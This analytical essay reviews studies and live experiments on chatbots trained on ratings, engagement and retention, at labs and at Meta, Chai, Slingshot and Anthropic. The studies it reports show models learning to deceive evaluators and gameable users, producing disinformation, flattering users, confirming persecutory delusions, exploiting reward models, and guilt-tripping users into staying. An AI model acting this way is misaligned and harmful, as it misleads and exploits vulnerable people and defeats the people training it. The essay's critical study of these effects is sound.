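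Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before, and most of them became less accurate, so a few careless people did not account for the average. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. They also tried to detect the wrong outputs from the model's internal activity, but a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than guessing.

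Wen's study is the strongest evidence that the problem isn't confined to simulated raters, but its tasks differ from those of Williams and colleagues. Wen's evaluators wanted the right answer and couldn't find it in the time allowed, whereas a person who wants permission to drink may know that the advice is bad. Williams and colleagues argue that the human results probably understate the problem, because a model cannot tailor its replies to an outside evaluator. That may be true of deception about facts, but it is less clear for flattery, which some people recognise and dislike, as the complaints about GPT-4o showed.

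### Larger models and other training methods

The original experiment used a small model, so Williams and colleagues repeated it with three versions of Google's Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour rose substantially in all three. The researchers also replaced KTO with a simpler method that trained the model to imitate only the best-rated conversations. The results were similar, but the model learned more slowly and less reliably.

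Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied the effect of model size more systematically. They trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters in three of the four settings, leaving out bookings. Half the simulated users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the other users.

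In the therapy setting, larger models did less harm. The rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model did less harm than every smaller one. But in the action-advice and political settings, larger models did more harm, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

The therapy and action-advice settings are similar, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the action-advice setting step by step to resemble the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The pattern came close to that of the therapy setting only after they also removed differences in how the two groups of users wrote, such as a validation-seeking tone. Larger models seem to be better at following an explicit cue to be careful, but also better at detecting when a user wants agreement.

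Size itself did not protect models in the therapy setting. Two models with 7 billion parameters that had not been through chat and safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. Protection could also fail late in training. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no increase in harm for the first half of training, then ended up worse than two smaller ones.

Existing safety tests were again poor predictors of which models would learn harmful behavior. Of the seven that Eshuijs and colleagues compared, only a sycophancy test stood out, and it was a strong predictor only in the action-advice setting. They also found that simulated users in both advice settings gave higher ratings when the chatbot asked questions. Models could therefore raise their ratings harmlessly by asking questions, and some of the larger ones did so in the therapy setting.

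Eshuijs and colleagues' training method may have left more of the earlier safety training intact than Williams and colleagues' did. It compared five replies to the same prompt, so a harmful habit could grow only if the model already produced such replies fairly often. Williams and colleagues selected the best-rated conversations from a pool of 160, so a single unusual reply could enter the training data. This difference matters for product design because a company that picks the most popular conversations from millions of users would be choosing from a far larger pool. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to the largest models or to real users' ratings.

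In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated audiences instead of a single user to train models to win customers, votes and social media engagement. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent. This happened even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites further work in which misaligned training examples or conversations with biased users led models towards manipulation or dishonesty.

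Longer conversations remain difficult to study this way. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, but training was unstable, and harm did not rise much above the level with one or two. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve. Ten turns is also short compared with the months some people spend talking to a companion chatbot.

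## Live experiments on deployed chatbots

In the experiments with simulated users, the researchers decided in advance which replies would earn good ratings. Companies with chatbots in use can train on real people's reactions and then test the result on more users. Meta has published experiments of this kind, as have Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends and fictional characters, and Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash. They used different signals, including heart reactions, conversation length and return visits, which changed the chatbots' behavior in different ways.

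### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta AI that differed only in the weight on P[Love], the predicted probability that a user would give a reply a heart. They assigned users to the versions at random and counted hearts over at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
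| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals of test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that even the larger gain is small in absolute terms. About 1,000 in every million replies received one initially, so a 28 per cent rise adds about 280. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 1 per cent to almost 19 per cent. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

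The helpfulness score, which comes from the reward model trained on paid annotators' judgements, fell by about 4 per cent at the lower weight and 16 per cent at the higher one. In their summary, Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is generous to the version with the larger gain. The evidence that safety declined is weaker, because they give no margin of error for the unsafe replies, and tripling the weight on hearts did not increase those replies further.

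Replies stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. In the training data, hearts were most common in emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing. In the live test, the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. P[Love] distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual replies, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Filtering the training data barely reduced P[Love]'s bias against justified refusals, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

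A user who leaves a heart has seen only one reply, so Han and colleagues checked how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns without comparisons. They took a public dataset of paired replies, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it good if annotators had preferred it and bad if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the better reply in new pairs. The lack of comparisons may matter less than people's reasons for leaving a heart. But the test was easier than Meta's task, because annotators had judged every reply in the dataset, whereas Meta's users leave most replies without a reaction.

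### Why the chatbot said goodbye

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training on hearts therefore taught the chatbot to say goodbye. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish or "ok". In another example, P[Love] gave a high score to a reply that answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

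Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies. When one user said their day was going badly, the original version offered to listen and finished by asking what was on their mind. The higher-scoring reply left out the question, said tough times are temporary, and introduced a list of support resources.

Watch time grows with every extra second, whereas a heart counts once, however long the conversation lasts, and users often give it at the end. Optimising for hearts therefore pushed Meta's chatbot towards ending conversations. A distressed person could still fare badly if the chatbot warmly said goodbye when they wanted to talk. Some companion apps instead answer a goodbye with reasons to stay.

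Thumbs-up ratings can have the same bias. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes work by another team at Meta, which found that users typically press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. The team linked this to the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. Users also tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question, so a model trained on these ratings favoured long answers over questions. The simulated users of Eshuijs and colleagues instead gave higher ratings to replies that asked questions. Training on simulated approval can therefore push a chatbot in the opposite direction from training on real approval.

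The goodbyes also weaken one argument for using hearts. Meta chose them partly because people who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. But that correlation comes from hearts people gave before Meta trained a chatbot to collect them. Satisfaction may lead a user both to leave a heart and to return, whereas a premature goodbye may prompt a heart but make the user less likely to return. Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the three versions, so their experiment does not show whether the extra hearts brought anyone back.

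### Conversation length and return at Chai

Chai Research had earlier made engagement its explicit goal. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a model fine-tuned on novels, because training on ordinary conversations had made the model bland. For each user message, the model wrote four candidate replies, a small reward model scored them, and the app showed the highest-scoring one. This selection happened as people chatted and did not change the chatbot's parameters.

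The researchers trained three reward models on users' behaviour. The first predicted that the user would keep talking after a reply, the second that the user would not press a button to get a different reply, and the third predicted both. Over 30 days, they compared the chatbot using each reward model with the same chatbot without one, on separate groups of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
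|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continuation increased length the most, but rewarding replies that users did not replace raised retention roughly twice as much. Perhaps a few bad replies drive people away for good, while a reply that draws one more message gives them no particular reason to return. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the evidence for a gap between the first two is only moderate, and the last two may not differ.

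All these gains are relative to a baseline that the paper does not report. A 30 per cent rise could mean that 13 per cent of users were active on day 30 instead of 10 per cent, or 1.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The paper is also unfinished, with placeholders where some figures should be.

Irvine and colleagues also tested rewarding user approval. Chai's app asked users to rate 5 per cent of replies, and 84 per cent of the ratings were the maximum four stars. Rewarding replies likely to get four stars changed conversation length by 1.2 per cent, well within the margin of error, while rewarding replies likely to get at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9 to 10 per cent. Avoiding poor replies lengthened conversations more than seeking the top rating did, but neither lengthened them nearly as much as rewarding length itself.

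Data from Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo also suggest that session length and how often people return can conflict. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the people with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, and that those with the most sessions had shorter ones. This is only a correlation, and people who like one long talk may differ from those who drop in often.

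A later paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Chai, Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concedes that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". It proposes instead measuring the average time each visitor spends on the app, on the grounds that good conversations hold people for longer. For a companion chatbot, that measure is very similar to watch time.

Such a measure might favour messages that put vulnerable users at risk. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of people, many of them heavy users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. When either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. When the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it was more than 50 per cent longer. These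 messages may not have prolonged the conversations, since people who were already absorbed may have prompted them. But a reward model that predicts continuation learns from such correlations whatever their cause.

### Engagement with Meta's characters

Nie and colleagues set out to increase engagement with characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They measured "breadth", the average share of periods in the test week in which people used the characters, and "depth", the average amount of use among people who used them at all. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new versions raised both measures in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8 per cent for breadth and 19.4 per cent for depth.

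The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It used these predictions to help pick good replies for the chatbot to imitate, but decided against using them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Ratings were biased towards endings, and the share that were positive also varied between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict a rating from the topic and ignore the quality of the reply. It could also credit the latest reply for satisfaction with an earlier one.

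The exception, V12, shows how a reward can fail under heavy optimisation. On prompts from the public, the reward model scored V12 higher than its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, against 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, it scored V12 higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. In the live test, breadth barely moved and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. This is extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes a model outside the conditions where the proxy was reliable. Nie and colleagues then aimed to keep the rate on public prompts below 65 per cent.

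The live test caught the fault in V12 because it measured how much people used the characters, not just the reward model's score, and the fault reduced that use. If the fault had increased use, it would have counted as a success.

In one experiment, the researchers removed emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not directly affect the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers think this happened because chatbots imitate the style of earlier turns, which were full of emojis. Since each new version trained partly on recent conversations with users, a habit could pass from one version to the next even if it wasn't rewarded.

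Engagement can rise for reasons other than flattery. When the team let characters generate images, breadth rose by 1.7 per cent, and by a further 2.1 per cent with a new version that sent images unasked and included other changes. But the measures don't show whether more people enjoyed the chatbots or a few used them more heavily. Suppose people chat on two days a week on average. If 1 per cent go from three days to seven, breadth rises by 2 per cent. It rises by the same amount if 4 per cent of users each chat on one extra day. Meta checked new versions for unsafe replies before release, but Nie and colleagues report no measure of users' wellbeing.

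### Return visits to a mental-health chatbot

Slingshot chose new system prompts for Ash based on how many users returned the next day. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight cycles of this process. In each, AI agents analysed recent conversations and drafted new prompts, clinical experts reviewed the drafts, and the company tested one to three of them on users for about 48 hours. It kept the prompt that most increased next-day return, unless none did better than the existing one or the best performers failed checks for safety and sycophancy.

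Multiplying the measured gains together gives a rise of 29.4 per cent, but that is too high because the winner of a noisy test has often been lucky. The researchers corrected for this by pulling each result towards 1.02 per cent, the average effect of all 19 prompts they had tested:

- adjusted gain = 1.02 + *b* × (observed gain − 1.02)
- *b* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²)

Here *s* is the standard error of the test, and *τ*, estimated at 1.88, is the spread of true effects among the prompts. In the first cycle, the observed gain was 5.91 per cent with a standard error of 5, so *b* was 0.12 and the adjusted gain was 1.6 per cent. Over all eight cycles, the adjusted gain was 13.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.4 to 22.7.

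Selecting prompts this way can be much faster than choosing a new model every few months. Generating a set of prompts cost $66 on average and took about an hour, so the two-day live test was the main limit on speed. Repeated selection could gradually favour prompts that made people dependent, even if no single test showed a clear effect.

Slingshot's checks did stop one bad candidate, a prompt that asked for brevity. Its effect on return visits was acceptable, but 13.8 per cent of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7 per cent under the existing prompt. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update. At Ash, though, selecting prompts for return visits didn't always favour flattery. One of only two prompts that individually produced a statistically clear gain in return visits was called "Honest over agreeable".

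In a second study, the company used simulated users to compare possible rewards before a live test. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, trained a model to predict 39 signals from users, including agreement, complaints, new insights and return visits. They then used different weightings of these predictions to select a chatbot's replies as simulated users continued 1,500 real conversations. A separate model estimated how likely each user was to return.

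Rewarding predicted return directly produced less than half the gain of rewarding a combination of 26 signals. Return depends so little on any one reply that the model could hardly distinguish between candidate replies, which supports Han and colleagues' warning about retention. Rewarding longer user messages made the simulated users more distressed and more inclined to brood, and lowered their estimated return.

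Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95 per cent of the combination's gain in estimated return. The simulated users also expressed less distress, but they wrote shorter messages, and Zhu, Cahn and colleagues conclude that the users were disclosing less rather than feeling better. A company that checked its logs only for signs of distress could mistake real people who had stopped confiding in its chatbot for people who felt better.

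One training method exploited the estimate of return, scoring well on it even though the chatbot's replies had collapsed into a repeated filler word. For the live test, Slingshot used a version trained on the combination of signals, and the paper reports that this version improved both retention and signs of therapeutic progress in users' messages.

None of these live tests at Meta, Chai or Slingshot measured how vulnerable users fared under the different versions. That gap is most striking at Slingshot, whose researchers describe Ash's users as vulnerable and acknowledge that whether users return to the app is only a proxy for the outcomes they care about. They defend the proxy by citing a study in which users who engaged more with Ash improved more on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. But people who were recovering may have found it easier to keep using the app, and people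 who got worse may have left without completing the questionnaire.

The researchers say that questionnaires burden users and that dropouts bias the results, whereas the app records return visits automatically. A company could reduce the burden by questioning only a random sample of each version's users, but it would need to follow up with people who had stopped using the chatbot. Retention figures don't distinguish people who left because they had recovered from those who left because they felt worse.

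## What ratings reward in real conversations

The experiments with simulated users do not show how often real people reward harmful replies. The most direct evidence comes from users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used language models to find conversations in which Claude might distort what a person believed, valued or did. They then compared users' ratings of those conversations with ratings in general.

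### Three kinds of risky conversation

The study calls a person disempowered if their beliefs about the world are inaccurate, their judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these outcomes. They rated three kinds, each on a scale from none to severe:

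- Reality distortion potential means that the chatbot may leave the user with false beliefs. A moderate case is endorsing a questionable belief without a caveat, and a severe one is confirming a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion potential means that the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, for instance by asking it whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or words that ought to express their own values, such as messages to a partner.

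Reality distortion usually involves a fault in the chatbot's replies, but the other two kinds can arise when the advice is sensible and the user relies on it too much. A high rating for such a conversation may mean only that the user got the help they asked for.

To measure how common these conversations are, the researchers drew 1,499,397 at random from Claude's consumer traffic in one week of December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with no apparent relevance, such as routine coding help. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233. Anthropic's own summary of the study gives these approximate rates, as shares of all the conversations sampled:

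| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Disempowerment potential was more common the more vulnerable the user seemed.

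In one group of severe cases, Claude told users over dozens of messages that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and treated technical glitches as proof. Flattering agreement was the most common way Claude distorted reality, far more common than inventing facts. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated. This resembles the feedback loop in which a system's output shapes the next signal it receives, although a transcript can't show whether the person would have held the same beliefs without Claude.

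The rates for severe cases are rough. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales to check the classifier, Opus, which chose the same level 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. But if Opus wrongly reported severe reality distortion in 1 per cent of the conversations it rated, those errors would account for the whole figure of 1 in 1,300, and 50 conversations are too few to rule that out. The rates could also be too low, because the screening model missed about 12 per cent of conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate check.

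OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The earlier figure of 0.15 per cent of users with possible heightened attachment comes from the same post, which puts the share of messages at 0.03 per cent. The post also estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

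With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent would be 560,000 people. OpenAI warns that the categories overlap, its detection system produces false alarms, and small changes in method could alter the estimates considerably. Its figures describe the state users seemed to be in, whereas Anthropic's describe what happened in the conversation. A person with signs of mania may have received a careful reply, so OpenAI's figures indicate how many people a bad reply might put at risk.

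### Approval above the baseline

The ratings came from a different sample of 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 79.8 per cent were positive. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the sample as a whole.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues reason that if users noticed disempowerment potential and disliked it, the ratings would be lower. Their result is good evidence that such conversations don't usually put people off at the time. It is weaker evidence that people prefer them, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who treat a chatbot as a confidant may approve of almost anything it writes. Topic doesn't seem to explain the result, since the researchers found a consistent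 pattern in every subject area. But they applied each rating to the whole conversation, and a user might have been approving of one helpful paragraph in a long conversation of otherwise bad advice.

Timing could also explain part of the gap. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.7 per cent a year later. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose, most sharply around June 2025, so these conversations came disproportionately from months when users rated everything more generously. If all of them had come from June to October 2025, when approval averaged 82.9 per cent, their approval rate would have been about 3 points above the baseline even if users liked them no better than any others. The paper describes no adjustment for timing, but timing alone could not produce a gap much larger than 3 points.

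The researchers also compared each topic's monthly popularity with how often it involved disempowerment potential. The two rose together for mental health, with a correlation of 0.92, and moved in opposite directions for software, at −0.92. This comparison adds little to the evidence from the ratings, because any two quantities that climb over the same 14 months will be strongly correlated. The researchers also point out that a risky topic could gain in relative popularity even if users disliked the change everywhere.

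People who leave ratings differ from typical users, which may matter for training. By November 2025, about 4 per cent of rated interactions showed moderate vulnerability, compared with about 1.8 per cent of ordinary conversations the following month. Vulnerable people may therefore supply roughly twice their share of the ratings. These figures don't prove that vulnerable people are more inclined to leave ratings, because a long, emotional conversation gives anyone more chances both to reveal distress and to rate something.

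The study reports ratings by kind of conversation, not by kind of user. It therefore doesn't show whether vulnerable people reward validation more than others do, as the invented example of the 2 per cent assumed. Outsiders can't easily find this out. Anthropic acknowledges that independent researchers must rely on analyses the laboratories choose to publish or on public datasets that may not reflect normal use. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage data.

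### After users acted

Some transcripts contained signs that a distortion had taken hold. The researchers called these cases "actualized". They found actualized reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of the December conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, and actualized action distortion in 0.018 per cent, or about 1 in 5,600. Both figures are probably underestimates, because a person can act on bad advice without mentioning it to the chatbot.

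In the rated sample, approval varied with the kind of distortion. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above the baseline when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of those beliefs, and most still held them. Approval was well below the baseline when users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many of them regretted it immediately, telling Claude "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

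Approval fell partly because of how distortion was defined. The classifier looked for expressions of regret, and someone who has just told a chatbot "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. People who sent Claude's words and were happy with the outcome would not have been counted, so the result doesn't show that most people who follow a chatbot's script come to regret it.

Approval was also well below the baseline when users had apparently adopted Claude's value judgements in place of their own, but this finding deserves little weight. The researchers could not find any genuine examples to test the classifier for this category, and the classifier detected no cases in the December sample.

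Even so, when users rate a conversation before the harm appears, asking them for a second rating a week later might catch regretted messages but would probably miss many false beliefs. A person with a false belief still thinks the chatbot was right, like the misled evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues. The company learns of a regretted message only if the user blames the chatbot and returns to rate the conversation, and someone who has lost a friend over a message may do neither.

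### Choosing between two replies

Controlled comparisons can show whether people prefer flattering or candid replies. The datasets of paired replies that companies use to train preference models can also show this, though less strictly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed such data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. They also found that selecting replies that a preference model scored highly sometimes led to less truthful replies.

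Agreement isn't always a fault, however, since a user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this when they analyzed three public datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to place each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They then calculated how much more often the more agreeable of two replies was preferred than the less agreeable one.

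| Dataset | Who chose between the replies | Gap for all claims, in percentage points | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, asked to pick the more helpful reply | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing two models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a project on differing values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

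The overall preference for agreement was modest, and it was often largest where the user was right. That weakens the claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like flattery. But in Chatbot Arena, whose voters most resemble ordinary users, the preference was much stronger when the user had made an invalid moral claim. It also grew with the stakes there, from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose.

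Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick the reply they like, while an annotator on a project about values may weigh the claim more carefully. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that produced the replies. Some subgroups could include little more than 100 comparisons, in which case a gap of −2.3 points would be indistinguishable from zero.

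### What a preference model favours

Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested whether a preference model of the kind used to train Claude favors disempowering replies, as users appear to. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited such a reply, for example by asking the chatbot to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. The researchers then told a smaller model to be as validating as possible and kept the 360 conversations in which it most often gave a disempowering reply.

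Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of the 360 prompts, without that instruction, and Opus judged which replies supported disempowerment. The preference model scored the replies, and the researchers looked at the top-scoring one from samples of increasing size. A larger sample selects more strongly for what the preference model favors, because the top reply has to outscore more alternatives. For comparison, the researchers used two artificial scorers, one that always chose a disempowering reply if it could and one that always avoided them.

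Picking the reply that the preference model scored highest did not clearly raise or lower the share of disempowering replies, however many replies were sampled. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but on these prompts it did not reliably select against disempowering ones.

How worrying that is depends on what counted as disempowering. In one example, a user with a report due had not eaten by early afternoon and asked Claude to "just decide for me". The preference model scored a reply that told the user to stop and eat at 0.84, and one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user at −0.14. Many people would choose the firmer reply, and it seems harmless. The prompts also covered conspiracy theories and feelings of persecution, but the paper reports only the overall result. The researchers add that their grader was noisy and sometimes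 classified near-identical replies differently.

A preference model could plausibly behave better than raw thumbs ratings for several reasons. It learns from comparisons between replies, so a user who approves of everything can't make one style of reply look better than another. Annotators usually have written guidelines and no personal stake in the answer. A person who suspects their partner of cheating may enjoy having the suspicion confirmed, but an annotator reading the same exchange can more easily notice that there is no evidence for it. Training for honesty and harmlessness can also offset a preference for agreement. The experiment did not include a preference model trained only on thumbs ratings, so it can't show how much each of these factors contributes.

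Written guidelines can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 appealing values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to turn each into grading instructions, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on scores from a judge that followed the instructions. For all 20 values, the trained model agreed inappropriately more often than one trained on instructions that favoured the opposite value. The average rates were 39.9 per cent and 36.9 per cent. When they chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions.

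## Randomised trials of flattering and attention-holding chatbots

Ratings of Claude's replies don't show whether users would have preferred more careful replies, or which kind would have served them better. Randomised trials can address both questions by randomly assigning people to chatbots that behave differently, then measuring how much people like each version and how it affects them. If people prefer the version that leaves them worse off, their approval is a poor guide for training.

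### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 2,405 people in the United States. The researchers work at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and a US National Science Foundation fellowship supported the lead author. Their 2025 preprint of the same title describes two of the experiments in more detail.

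In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had supposedly done. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

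In the live experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages, in a session of about 20 minutes. The chatbot had instructions to treat each participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

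| Measure | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the flattering chatbot scored about 10 per cent lower on willingness to repair the relationship (95 per cent interval for the difference, −0.75 to −0.22). This score combined willingness to apologise, to do something to improve the situation, and to change one's own behaviour. People also trusted the flattering chatbot more, rating its competence and integrity 8 to 9 per cent higher. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of those who had read approval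 apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had read disapproval.

One possible reason is that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Neither a warm tone nor being told that an AI had written the reply changed people's judgements of the conflict, although people trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed human. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

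The flattering chatbot in the live experiment was realistic, since it approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did. When Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the community had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average. The disapproving chatbot was less realistic, because few companies would tell a model to treat its users' conduct as morally unacceptable. None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, and the researchers had found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, part of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than flattery making them less so.

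It is also uncertain how much of the effect in the live chat was harmful. Nobody judged who was at fault in these disputes, which the researchers had chosen to be ambiguous and fairly minor, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Fault was clearer in the imagined disputes because the Reddit community had reached a verdict, but participants had no relationship of their own at stake.

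All three experiments measured intentions immediately after the advice, but other research suggests that people do act on chatbots' advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised chatbots, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly, so people don't follow AI advice blindly.

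People preferred the flattering chatbot, but only modestly. In the live chat they rated its quality 9 per cent higher, which implies that they gave even the disapproving chatbot about 5 out of 7. A candid but kinder chatbot might have narrowed the gap further. But a company comparing two versions on many users could detect a much smaller gap, and would probably release the flattering version.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, because the effects persisted across demographics, personalities and levels of familiarity with AI. This resembles the version of the earlier invented example in which most people slightly prefer validation, so the highest-scoring policy is to validate everyone. The effects could still be much stronger in a small group, but the experiments were not designed to find one.

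### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Companion apps sometimes answer a goodbye with an appeal to guilt or a hint that the chatbot has more to say. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often this happens and whether it works. Harvard Business School, where De Freitas is based, partly funded the study.

To audit six apps, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app. On PolyBuzz, 59 per cent of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, compared with 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. None of the replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, did so.

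De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether such replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else. Rewarding engagement does not always produce them, since training on hearts made Meta's chatbot say goodbye more often. Of the five apps that used these tactics, Chai had the lowest rate, even though it had published experiments rewarding longer conversations. On some of the apps, the researchers talked to popular fictional characters, which may have been designed to be possessive.

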